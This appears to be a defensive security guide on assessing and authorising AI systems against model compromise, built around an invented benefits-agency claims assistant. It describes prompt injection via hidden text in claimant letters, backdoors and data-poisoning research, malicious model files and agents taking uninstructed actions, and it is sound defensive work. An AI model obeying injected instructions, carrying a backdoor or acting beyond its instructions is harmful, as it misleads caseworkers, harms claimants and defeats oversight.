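# Model compromise in security plans, risk assessments and continuous monitoring

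## What model compromise is and how systems are authorised

Model compromise is a security failure in which an adversary has altered an AI model, stolen it, made it unavailable or gained influence over its outputs. The adversary may act through the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), its data, its code or its inputs. Someone who copies the weights from a server has compromised the model, and so has a member of the public who hides instructions in a document that the model processes.

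Large organisations already have procedures for deciding whether a computer system is safe enough to run. US federal agencies follow the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Staff describe the system, choose protections for it, test them and give the results to a senior official, who either accepts the remaining risk or refuses to let the system run. The procedure developed around conventional software, where staff can usually trace a security flaw to a particular place in the code and eventually patch it. They may not be able to do this with a poisoned model, which is one whose training data or training process an attacker has tampered with.

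### The parts of a deployed model

A model in service is more than a file of weights. The example here is the claims assistant, an invented system with invented figures. A benefits agency took an open-weight language model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The agency fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 40,000 of its own case notes and runs it in its own cloud. The model reads 2,000 claims from the public each working day, or 500,000 a year, drafts a summary of each and advises which team should handle it. It can read and write case records. A second model, hosted by a vendor, translates documents. The agency rates the whole system as moderate impact, meaning a failure could do serious but not catastrophic harm.

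The claims assistant's weights are numbers in a set of files, which an intruder can copy, replace or alter like any other files. Training produced these numbers, first on the developer's data, which the agency has never seen, and then on the 40,000 case notes. Ordinary code loads the weights, feeds them text and turns the result back into words. The agency also supplies system instructions, a standing text that precedes every claim and lists, for example, the teams and what a summary must contain. The system retrieves documents such as earlier case records or a page of benefit rules. It also has tools, which are functions the model uses to look up records or write to them.

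System instructions, retrieved documents and the claim all reach the model as text, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from a sentence in a claimant's letter. An attacker who can get text into the model's input therefore does not need access to the server.

Security staff may meet a coarser division in *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the non-profit research organisation MITRE. It splits an AI system into four elements: environment (network, computing and storage), platform (operating system and application software), model, and data. Every risk must be addressed in at least one of them. The division suits an assessor who already thinks in layers, but it defines data as the material for training and tuning. Retrieved documents and incoming claims, the parts of the claims assistant that outsiders can write to, therefore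 do not clearly fit any of the four elements.

### What compromise does to a model

Security work classifies harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST (2024) takes these terms from US statute in a quick start guide for small organisations. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see information, integrity means nobody improperly modifies or destroys it, and availability means access to it is timely and reliable. All three apply to models, with some adjustment.

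A loss of integrity is clearest when an attacker changes a model's weights or training data. The attacker might plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Prompt injection, text in the input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, fits the statutory wording less well because the attacker alters none of the agency's files. The improper modification comes afterwards, in the summary or case record that the model writes. The definition of model compromise includes influence over outputs because a plan that protects only stored files would miss this modification.

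Kressel and colleagues offer a useful rule for confidentiality. If a locally run model stays unchanged while it handles sensitive information, that exposure cannot cause the model itself to leak the information later. If the model changes after the exposure, its owner must assume that it now contains the information and protect the model accordingly. Processing daily claims doesn't change the claims assistant's weights, though the claims may remain in logs. Fine-tuning on the 40,000 case notes did change the weights, so a thief who copied them might be able to extract details of people's cases. Stealing the base model would gain the thief nothing, since anyone can download it.

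Availability tends to get less attention. DoD (2025), the US Defense Department's guide to applying the framework to AI, states that confidentiality and integrity are often the primary objectives, but adds that people who depend on a model for timely information need it to be running. If an attacker deletes the claims assistant's weights or overloads it with requests, staff have to read 2,000 claims themselves each day it is down.

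### Compromise, error and models that exceed their instructions

The definition requires an adversary. It excludes ordinary errors, such as a model misreading a faint scan, and cases where a model oversteps its instructions with no attacker present.

US agencies have drawn the second of these boundaries. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with limited supervision. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order tells agencies to use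 this term instead of "artificial intelligence".) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says an action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. Actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor therefore count as instructed by the attacker, and belong with model compromise. If an agent breaks into another company's system of its own accord, it has caused a control incident and the other company has suffered a cybersecurity incident, but nobody has compromised the agent.

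This test gives a clear answer once the cause is known, but investigators usually start without knowing it. Suppose a disability claim turns up in the wrong team's queue, with a summary that omits the medical letter. The claims assistant may have misread the letter. The claimant's file may have contained hidden text instructing the model to ignore it. Or the model may have edited a record without being asked, to remove an apparent duplicate. All three would appear in the case record as a wrong entry under the assistant's account. Running the claim again may not reveal the cause, because AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports this difficulty from a NIST workshop held in May 2026.

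The cause still matters because the remedies differ. A misread scan calls for a better scan or a human check. If the model has a backdoor, every past claim containing the trigger is suspect, and there are 500,000 claims a year. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a similar split in its incident-response guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Kressel and colleagues argue that a defence should also address accidental threats, since their consequences may be similar. That seems right for planning, because the agency should be able to stop the assistant and correct its records without first proving an attack.

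### The seven steps of authorisation

Circular A-130, a White House budget office policy, requires federal agencies to implement the NIST framework. Other organisations may adopt it voluntarily. The 2018 edition is the second revision, and NIST's updates page listed no later one as of February 2026. The framework's central figure is the authorising official, the senior person who accepts the remaining risk and allows a system to operate. The table lists the main documents and the people behind them.

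| Step | Main documents | Who prepares them | Who approves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Organisation-wide risk assessment | Senior officials for risk, security and privacy | No separate approver |
| Categorise | System description; impact rating | System owner, with the owner of the information for the rating | Authorising official or a representative |
| Select | Security plan; monitoring strategy | System owner | Authorising official or a representative |
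| Implement | Security plan, revised to match the finished system | System owner | No fresh approval until the authorise step |
| Assess | Assessment plan and report; plan of action and milestones | Assessor for the plan and report; system owner for the plan of action | Authorising official or a representative approves the assessment plan; the official reviews the plan of action |
| Authorise | Authorisation package; authorisation decision | System owner assembles the package | Authorising official alone |
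| Monitor | Updated versions of the above; regular status reports | System owner and assessor | Authorising official decides whether the risk is still acceptable |

In the prepare step, the organisation assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and sets the authorisation boundary, which defines everything that one authorisation decision covers. For the claims assistant, the organisation must decide whether the vendor's translation model falls inside that boundary.

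To categorise the system, its owner rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do for each type of information. A limited adverse effect is rated low, a serious one moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one high. The system takes the highest of these ratings, which NIST calls the high-water mark, so one moderate rating for integrity is enough to make an otherwise low system moderate. Because the claims assistant handles personal information, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the rating before the authorising official does.

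The rating guides the select step. The owner usually starts from a baseline, the standard set of controls (numbered security requirements) for a low, moderate or high impact system, and tailors it to the system's own risks. The security plan records the result and has to describe each control in enough detail for one person to build it and another to check it. In June 2026, NIST replaced its 2006 guide to writing these plans with *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026). The security plan is now one of three connected "system plans", along with the privacy and supply chain plans, according to NIST's release notice, *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*. The supply chain plan matters for an agency that downloads its model from somebody else.

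Controls rarely turn out as planned, so during the implement step the owner revises the plan to describe the controls as built. An assessor then checks whether they work. The authorising official decides how independent that assessor must be. If the owner fixes a fault, the assessor tests again and adds the new finding, but NIST does not allow the original result to be changed. The plan of action and milestones lists the faults the owner still has to fix, with the tasks, resources and completion dates.

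In the authorise step, an authorising official judges whether the system's risk is acceptable. The authorisation package contains the plans, the assessment reports, the plan of action and an executive summary. A representative may approve the earlier documents on the official's behalf, but only the official can accept the risk. The decision normally comes with conditions and an expiry date, though the official may drop the expiry date if monitoring is good enough to support a continuing authorisation.

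Monitoring then runs until the agency retires the system. Staff watch for changes, reassess controls on a schedule and report to the authorising official. A significant change can send the system back to any earlier step.

### Where the process fits badly

The framework does not exempt AI. NIST describes it as suitable for any type of system or technology, and DoD applies the traditional process to AI systems, with tailoring. The problem is with the evidence the process normally collects.

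A vulnerability scan, a staple of the assess and monitor steps, compares the software on a machine with a catalogue of known flaws. When it finds a match, the fix is usually a newer version. The scan can't check what a model's weights do. Somebody could slip false examples into the claims assistant's 40,000 case notes before fine-tuning, so that the model sends any claim containing a certain phrase to the wrong team. The training run would still produce a valid file of numbers, which contains no outdated package and matches no entry in the catalogue. The agency could patch every package, receive an empty scan report and still have a model that misroutes those claims. A checksum reveals changes to a file, but it wouldn't expose the problem if the agency first computed it after the tampering. The scan is still worth running because an intruder may well reach the weights through an unpatched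 server.

Testing a model's behaviour is harder than testing most controls. An assessor can type a wrong password and expect a refusal every time, but nobody can write down the correct summary of every claim in advance. A backdoor will also go undetected if the test claims happen to lack its trigger phrase. Kressel and colleagues call models "essentially opaque" and warn that assessors who use criteria from conventional systems may miss threats specific to AI.

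The same guide adapts only the prepare, select and assess steps and treats the other four as largely unaffected, which looks too optimistic for monitoring. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the 2026 NIST workshop found that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may not capture prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. A prompt injection against the claims assistant would arrive as a claim through the proper channel, and the assistant would write to the case record with permissions it legitimately holds. The vendor could also replace its translation model overnight without the agency noticing. NIST warned in 2018, without mentioning AI, that changes by external providers can be difficult to detect.

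## Drawing the boundary and recording where each model came from

An authorising official accepts the risk of everything inside the authorisation boundary, so the system owner needs to settle early which models are inside it. For conventional software, that usually depends on who runs the servers. The boundary is harder to draw for models, because an agency may hold the weights itself, use a model inside a cloud service, or send text to a vendor whose weights it will never see.

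### The Assess Only process

Version 2 of DoD's AI guide (July 2025) contains the most explicit rule. It requires an authorisation to operate (ATO), the formal approval used by US agencies, for the infrastructure that hosts a model but not for the model itself. The model goes through a process called Assess Only, in which staff identify the security requirements that apply to the model, tailor them and test the model against them. Staff add the results to the infrastructure's authorisation package, and an assessor reviews the package. The authorising official then makes one decision about the whole system, with no separate approval for the model.

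"Assess Only" requires substantial evidence, including where the organisation got the model, how the developer trained it, the results of scans and security tests, and the records of purchases and changes. The same rule applies to on-site servers, clouds and weapons. Small devices at the edge of a network are a partial exception. If such a device has itself gone through Assess Only, the model's evidence goes into the package that already holds the device's evidence. The environment where staff train a model also needs its own authorisation.

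DoD assesses models separately from the systems that run them because it considers a model "technology below the system level". Defence organisations already treat commercial applications and open-source packages this way, assessing each one before incorporating it into an authorised system. Model weights do nothing until some infrastructure loads them, and that infrastructure controls who can reach the model and what gets logged. Separate assessment also saves time, because a team can usually add a model to an approved system without a new authorisation, although the authorising official makes the final decision.

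*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes authorisation as a judgement about how people, processes and technology work together on a particular mission. By that standard, approving the weights alone would mean little, since the same model could be harmless in one system and dangerous in another.

Assess Only has a weakness for the same reason. DoD describes a model as an algorithm and a data set, which leaves out the system instructions, the retrieved documents and the permissions on the model's tools. For the claims assistant, the invented benefits system, the model team could show that the model summarises claims accurately, and the infrastructure team could show that only the assistant's account can write to case records through the tool. Neither team would have tested whether a sentence in a claimant's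 letter can make the assistant misuse that account. DoD calls for testing in realistic conditions and for retesting the model after administrators change the infrastructure. But it says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" on how much evidence is enough, so the system owner should make somebody responsible for testing the assembled system.

Another gap is that DoD says authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, though performance figures should inform their decisions. A poisoned model that sends certain claims to the wrong team will look like a performance problem at first, so staff may refer it to people who aren't looking for an attacker.

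The guide is advice for defence organisations and doesn't bind a civilian benefits agency, but the agency can still borrow the guide's distinction between systems and models. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new process that, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, replaces the framework the guide relies on. But DoD's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches each of the five new phases to steps of the old framework, so the distinction may well survive.

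### Who runs which controls

A system owner can rely on controls that other parties run in whole or in part. An inherited control is one that another party runs and that an assessor has already tested, such as the locks and guards at a data centre. In a shared control, which NIST calls a hybrid control, the provider runs one part and the customer runs another. Kressel and colleagues say that controls on AI services are typically hybrid, whether the service runs on the agency's premises or in a cloud. The security plan therefore has to state exactly which part each party runs.

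In access control, for example, a cloud platform can check that a user has logged in properly, but only the system owner can decide which users may replace the model's weights. If the plan marks access control as "inherited", the owner might never make that decision.

The table applies this principle to three common arrangements. A particular contract may divide the work differently.

| Arrangement | Usually inherited | Usually shared | The customer's own |
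|---|---|---|---|
| Weights held in-house | Physical security; agency-wide services such as staff vetting | Access control; logging | Integrity of the weights; fine-tuning data; patches to the software that runs the model; instructions, tools and accounts |
| Model in an authorised cloud service | Physical security; server patches; protection of the provider's stored weights | Access control; logging; change control, where the provider releases versions and the customer tests and selects one | Choice of model; any fine-tuning data; instructions, tools and accounts |
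| Vendor's model reached over an interface | Only what the vendor's authorisation or other assessed evidence supports | Protection of text in transit; login credentials; notice of incidents and model changes | What to send; checks on what comes back; a fallback if the service stops |

An agency that holds the weights in-house does most of the work itself but can inspect nearly everything. It can hash the files, test a new version before using it and keep the old one. It still needs evidence for any controls it inherits. DISA's *Risk Management Framework* describes how the Defense Information Systems Agency, which hosts systems for other defence bodies, changed its approach because responsibilities and evidence had not always been clear to its customers. The agency now offers them packages of inheritable controls, including a package of policy controls that went through the Assess Only process.

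An authorised cloud service removes some of that work, but Carroll says programme managers and contractors often wrongly assume that its provisional authorisation covers whatever a customer does with it. A different mission, with different staff and procedures, currently needs its own authorisation. The federal programme FedRAMP authorises cloud services for government use, but DoD accepts a FedRAMP authorisation by itself only for public information and requires extra controls for non-public information. A customer should also confirm that the authorisation covers the model service it plans to use, because the provider may have added that service after the original assessment.

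Customers have the least control over a model they reach through an interface. Kressel and colleagues note that a model's source and hosting may limit how far its user can manage changes. The vendor's servers will normally be outside the customer's boundary because the customer cannot configure or inspect them, but somebody still has to accept their risk. DoD (2022), the instruction behind the AI guide, requires an authorising official for every system that a defence organisation runs or that operates on its behalf. The AI guide also requires a written agreement for connections that cross the boundary, describing how the systems interact and under what authority. One purpose of the agreement is to prevent security staff from mistaking the AI system's traffic for an attack.

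For the claims assistant, the boundary should include the fine-tuned model, the code that runs it, the system instructions, the store of retrieved documents, the tools and the account the model uses to access case records. It should also include the environment where the agency fine-tuned the model, unless that environment already has its own authorisation. The vendor's translation service stays outside the boundary, with an agreement covering the connection. Translated text enters the boundary as part of the assistant's input. The agency should trust this text no more than the original claim, because hidden instructions can survive translation and a compromised translation model could add new ones.

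### What the inventory record contains

Once the boundary is settled, the system owner needs a record of every model the system uses, whether inside or outside it. An assessor uses the record to confirm that the model under test is the one in service. If a publisher later withdraws a release, the security team checks the record to see whether the agency is running it.

The record starts with the base model, its publisher, the exact version and the date and place of download. It should also hold a cryptographic hash of each file, because publishers can change files while keeping the model's name. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The hashes should cover the weights, the configuration files and the tokeniser, which splits text into the units a model reads, because changes to any of these can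 alter the model's behaviour.

Fine-tuning may rewrite the weights or produce an adapter, a smaller file of extra weights that loads alongside the base model. An adapter needs its own entry, since an attacker could replace it without changing the base model's hashes. Converted copies need entries too. Staff often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory, and the resulting files don't match the publisher's hashes.

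For fine-tuning data, the record should show where the examples came from, who selected them and who changed them. NSA (2025), joint guidance from six American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends signing the original data, having each person who revises it sign the revision, and keeping those entries in a database that allows additions but no silent edits. Software should check the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. If each of the claims assistant's 40,000 case notes had its own hash, staff could find an altered note, whereas a single hash for the whole collection would show only that something had changed.

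The remaining entries describe what surrounds the model. They include the current version of the system instructions, who approves changes to them, and who can write to each retrieval source. For each tool, they list what it can do and its service account, which is the identity under which software logs in. Two agencies could run identical weights and face very different risks if only one lets its model edit records.

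### What a valid signature proves

A hash is useful only if the agency has a trustworthy value to compare it with. An attacker who can replace a model on a download site may also be able to replace the hash posted next to it. A digital signature makes this harder by tying the hashes to the publisher's identity.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, develops a widely supported tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool's first full version in April 2025. In June, OpenSSF (2025) introduced a specification for the signatures, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and others. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is already adopting the standard. Signing is particularly important for models because the team that trains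 a foundation model is generally not the team that deploys it, as OpenSSF points out.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that, to sign a model, the publisher first uses software to hash every file and list each file's path and hash in a manifest. The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key. After downloading the model, the agency uses software to recompute the hashes, compare them with the manifest and check the signature. If somebody has altered a listed file, the check fails.

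Publishers can sign models with their own keys or use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an account with an identity provider, such as a company login. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person checking a model to enter the expected signer and identity provider. Sigstore records each signature in a public, append-only log, according to the PyPI page *Model Signing*. A publisher can search that log for signatures it didn't make.

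A valid signature therefore shows that the expected identity signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. Google (2025) describes the benefit as letting users verify that an application's model is exactly the one its developer created. This depends on timing at both ends. If an intruder swaps the weights after training but before signing, the publisher will sign the intruder's version. And if the agency checks the signature on download but never when it loads the model, someone could replace the files in between. (Routine checks in service are part of continuous monitoring.)

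The agency also has to check who signed the model. In PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, the security company Mithril edited an open-weight model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a publisher's name with one letter missing. Google (2023) argues that signatures make such attacks detectable, because the altered model will either fail verification or be traceable to the attacker. But an attacker can validly sign a model under their own identity, so the signature protects an agency only if someone notices that the name is wrong.

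A signature also does not show that the publisher's training was clean. Some large training sets are lists of web addresses, and the owners of those sites sometimes let their domains expire. Whoever buys the domains can change what the next developer downloads. NSA reports that an attacker could gain enough control of some datasets to poison them for about $60. A developer who trained on the altered pages would sign the resulting model in good faith, and every check would pass. Kressel and colleagues point out more generally that a trusted supplier may have been compromised without knowing it.

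Google proposed to supplement signatures with SLSA, a specification for recording how software was built. For a model, such a record could link the weights to a particular training process. It would help investigators trace a dataset they already knew was bad, but it wouldn't help them discover that it was bad.

When fine-tuning rewrites the weights, as it did for the claims assistant, the publisher's signature no longer covers them. The agency should verify the base model, keep an untouched copy, record the training run and then sign the new files itself. The agency's signature has the same limits as the publisher's, and would be just as valid on a model trained on tampered case notes.

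### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It lets an organisation search all its systems for a faulty library without asking each team. DoD asks for one, where applicable, as part of a model's Assess Only evidence. A conventional SBOM would list the libraries that run the claims assistant but would not normally describe the 40,000 case notes.

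An AI bill of materials lists models and datasets as well as software. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both began as formats for ordinary software. GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for checking these records, shows how the information fits into CycloneDX. A model becomes a "machine-learning-model" component with a model card (a structured description) attached, and each training set becomes a "data" component. SPDX has had separate profiles for AI and datasets since version 3.0.

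Government guidance suggests what information to record in the formats. The general list is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with foreign partners in July 2026. It updates a list from 2021. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian partner, says that the elements apply to all software but that AI systems may need more.

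The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had supplied such additions in May. Its seven groups of entries cover the bill of materials itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. A model's entry includes its producer, version, hash, licence, training methods and lineage, meaning the earlier models it derives from. A dataset's entry includes its origin, sensitivity and hash. If the person compiling the list can't access a model's files, they should mark the hash as unknown so that the authorising official can see the gap.

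The list is voluntary and has no dedicated entry for system instructions or service accounts, which the inventory for a model with tools needs. The working group recognised that recording a system's level of autonomy could help people assess the damage from a compromise, but decided against a separate entry for it. The agency should add these entries itself, because the claims assistant's permission to write to case records is one of the most important facts about its risk.

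A bill of materials may also be inaccurate. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not a standard, Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model's lineage without providing a way to verify it cryptographically. The G7 list includes a signature by the author of the bill of materials. The signature shows who compiled the bill and whether anyone has changed it, but the author could still have been mistaken about the training data. The working group says that a bill of materials is insufficient without tools to act on it, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

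### The record for the claims assistant

The record below covers both models in the invented system. Its details are also invented, including the assumption that the base model's developer signs its releases.

| Entry | Claims model, run by the agency | Translation model, run by the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | Open-weight language model, fixed to the release that the agency downloaded | Product name known; model version undisclosed |
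| File hashes | One for each file, before and after fine-tuning | Unknown, because the agency cannot access the files |
| Signature | Developer's signature verified on the base model; agency's signature on the fine-tuned model | None that the agency can check |
| Adapters | None, because fine-tuning rewrote the weights | Unknown |
| Training data | Developer's data unknown; 40,000 case notes from the agency, each with a hash and a source | Unknown |
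| System instructions | Current version, hash and approver on file | Vendor's instructions, if any, unknown |
| Retrieval sources | Benefit rules, which staff edit; earlier case records, which contain claimants' words and the assistant's own entries | Unknown |
| Tools | Look up case records; write to case records | None granted by the agency |
| Service accounts | One account with read and write access to case records | One credential for sending documents and receiving translations |

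The claims model's record is nearly complete, but it lacks much of the information about the developer's training data. The agency cannot fill that gap, so it has to test the model's behaviour as well as check its files. The entry for retrieval sources also shows that the assistant writes to case records and later reads them, which creates a problem that neither a hash nor a signature would catch. If a malicious claim gets false text into one summary, the assistant may retrieve that text months later while handling another claim, when it looks like an official record. The agency can reduce this risk by labelling the assistant's entries and keeping them out of retrieval until staff have approved them.

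Most of the translation model's entries are unknown. The agency can't fill them in by inspecting the model, but it could negotiate for the vendor to identify the model version with each translation and give notice before changing it. NSA advises customers to seek assurances about a foundation model's data sources, and to strongly consider requiring formal certification that the provider's systems are free of known compromised data. Because this certification covers only known compromised data, a vendor could honestly certify a dataset containing poison that nobody has found.

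If the vendor refuses, the agency can keep the service and present the unknowns to the authorising official, or it can host a translation model itself instead. Hosting would let the agency record the hashes and pin the version. It would also make the agency responsible for protecting and updating a second set of weights, and the original training data would probably remain unknown.

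## Writing the ways a model can be compromised into the threat model

The inventory lists which models a system uses and who can write to them. The threat model adds who might attack the system, how, and what harm would follow. Published catalogues of attacks supply much of this material, but their categories are broad. "Data poisoning", for example, includes both a foreign government buying expired web domains and a caseworker editing a few case notes. No single test could cover both, so the system owner has to turn each category into specific events that could happen in the system.

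### From a category to a threat statement

A threat statement has five parts: who acts, what access they need, which component they reach, what changes and what harm follows. For example, the NIST catalogue *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes indirect prompt injection as prompt injection by a third party rather than by the model's own user. The attacker needs control of a resource that the model will read, such as a document or web page. The catalogue doesn't identify the attacker, because that depends on the system.

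The owner of the claims assistant, the invented benefits system, can fill in the missing parts of the statement from the inventory. The model reads documents that claimants submit, so the attacker could be a claimant with access through the ordinary claim form. The affected component is the model's input. The attack changes the summary, and a caseworker who relies on it may make the wrong decision. The full statement would read: "A claimant uses the ordinary claim form to submit a letter containing hidden instructions. The claims model follows them and leaves a disqualifying fact out of its summary, so a caseworker approves a claim that the agency should refuse."

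Many risk registers contain a shorter version, "the model may be vulnerable to prompt injection". An assessor who had only this version might type hostile instructions into a staff screen, which an outsider could never reach, and not think to upload a letter. With the full version, the assessor knows where to start the test and what to look for in the result. The full version also describes the harm, which the person rating the risk can use to judge its severity.

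A threat model becomes unmanageable if every variation of an attack gets its own statement. Instructions in white text and in tiny print can share a statement, since the same person would use the same access to reach the same component. A separate statement is worthwhile when the actor, the access or the component differs, because the agency will probably need a different control.

Some attacks need access at two points. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attacker has to influence the training data and later get the trigger into an input. A statement about a backdoor should name both points. The second is easy in the claims assistant because the public writes the claims. The agency's best chance of stopping the attack is therefore to protect the case notes.

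### What NIST and MITRE each supply

NIST's catalogue sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For generative models, it describes four kinds of access: control of training data, control of the model itself, control of resources that the model reads, and the ability to send it queries. A system owner can identify who has each kind. For the claims assistant, caseworkers wrote the notes it was trained on, and administrators can replace the weights. Claimants and staff both write text that the model reads, but only staff see its output.

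How much an attacker knows about a model is easy to overlook. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers who know everything about a model from those who can only query it, with many cases in between. Outsiders may know more about the agency's fine-tuned model than the agency assumes, because anyone can download the base model and practise attacks on it, and some attacks developed on one model also work on others.

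The catalogue covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, but not conventional attacks on the surrounding computers, which other catalogues cover. A system owner who used it alone would therefore miss an intruder who copies the weights from an unpatched server. Model extraction is numbered NISTAML.031 in the index for predictive systems but is missing from the index for generative systems, although the text discusses extraction from language models. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues has also carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins. A threat model that cites the catalogue should therefore give the attack's name as well as its number.

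MITRE ATLAS follows the steps of an attack, listing techniques under the attacker's immediate aims, called tactics, such as reconnaissance or exfiltration (getting data out). MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, and intends the two to complement each other. Kressel and colleagues say its contents come from observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams.

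Since September 2025, ATLAS has also labelled techniques by maturity. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by a threat actor in a real incident. A system owner can copy the label into a threat statement so the authorising official can see whether the evidence comes from a laboratory. Because the label covers the technique's history across all organisations, it can't show how likely the technique is to be used against a particular agency.

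ATLAS changes quickly. The September 2025 release had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. An undated page from EC-Council, a training and certification body, lists 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies, though its count of techniques may include sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. The threat model should record which release its author used.

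Reviewers disagree about how well ATLAS covers AI agents. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds gaps in how ATLAS treats systems that coordinate agents, and objects that it relies on documented attacks rather than anticipating new ones. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) counts ATLAS's coverage of attacks on trust between agents among its strengths. MITRE added many agent techniques between the two papers, which may explain some of the disagreement. The objection about documented attacks still holds, and it matters to defence organisations because DoD relies heavily on ATLAS for the threat tables in its guide. A system owner should therefore use NIST's categories to check for attacks that nobody has reported yet.

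### A tampered or malicious model file

Ordinary malicious code is one of two things an attacker can hide in a model file. Files in Python's pickle format, which many developers have used to share models, can run commands as soon as a program opens them, before the model processes any input. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this because they hold only numbers and descriptive text.

In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models. One opened a connection that let an outsider control the machine that loaded it. JFrog suspected that researchers might have made that one. Its report is better evidence that such files reach the repository than that criminals have used them successfully.

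The attacker can instead alter the weights. The file then contains no code for a malware scanner to find, and opening it does nothing unusual. Mithril demonstrated this in 2023 by uploading an altered model called PoisonGPT. Vassilev and colleagues cite laboratory work in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived when someone else fine-tuned it or gave it further safety training, so the agency can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a base model. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical method for planting backdoors that no test could detect, though nobody has shown that it is practical.

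Malicious code in a model file and altered weights need separate threat statements. The code gives the attacker access to the agency's server, and a scanner might detect it. Altered weights let the attacker influence the model's answers, and a scanner won't detect them.

### Poisoned training or fine-tuning data

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. An attacker who had to control 0.1% of a large model's training set would need an enormous amount of text, which suggested that size offered some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

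The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word, so larger models trained on proportionally more text. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

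To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the text with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That was 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The share was about 0.0035% for the smallest model, more than 20 times higher, yet the results were similar. The absolute number of poisoned documents mattered, and adding clean text did little to weaken their effect.

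A second set of experiments is closer to the claims assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, a range that includes the agency's 40,000 case notes. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The models behaved normally without the trigger, even when given a similar phrase. The pattern held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

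The agency should not treat 250 examples, about 0.6% of its collection of notes, as a safety threshold. That figure comes from one simple backdoor in models trained from scratch, and a backdoor that sends certain claims to the wrong team might take more or fewer. The result still implies that the agency can't protect itself by adding more notes. The owner should instead ask how many notes one person could write or edit without anyone else checking them.

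All of this evidence comes from the laboratory. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show that a backdoor from early training would survive the further training developers normally give a model. In another experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German on a trigger, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also note that nobody has closely studied how easily an attacker could get into fine-tuning data. But the claims assistant's last training was fine-tuning, so there would be no later round that might weaken poison in the case notes. The caseworker who edits those notes is therefore in a better position than a stranger who poisons web pages.

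### Prompt injection through documents

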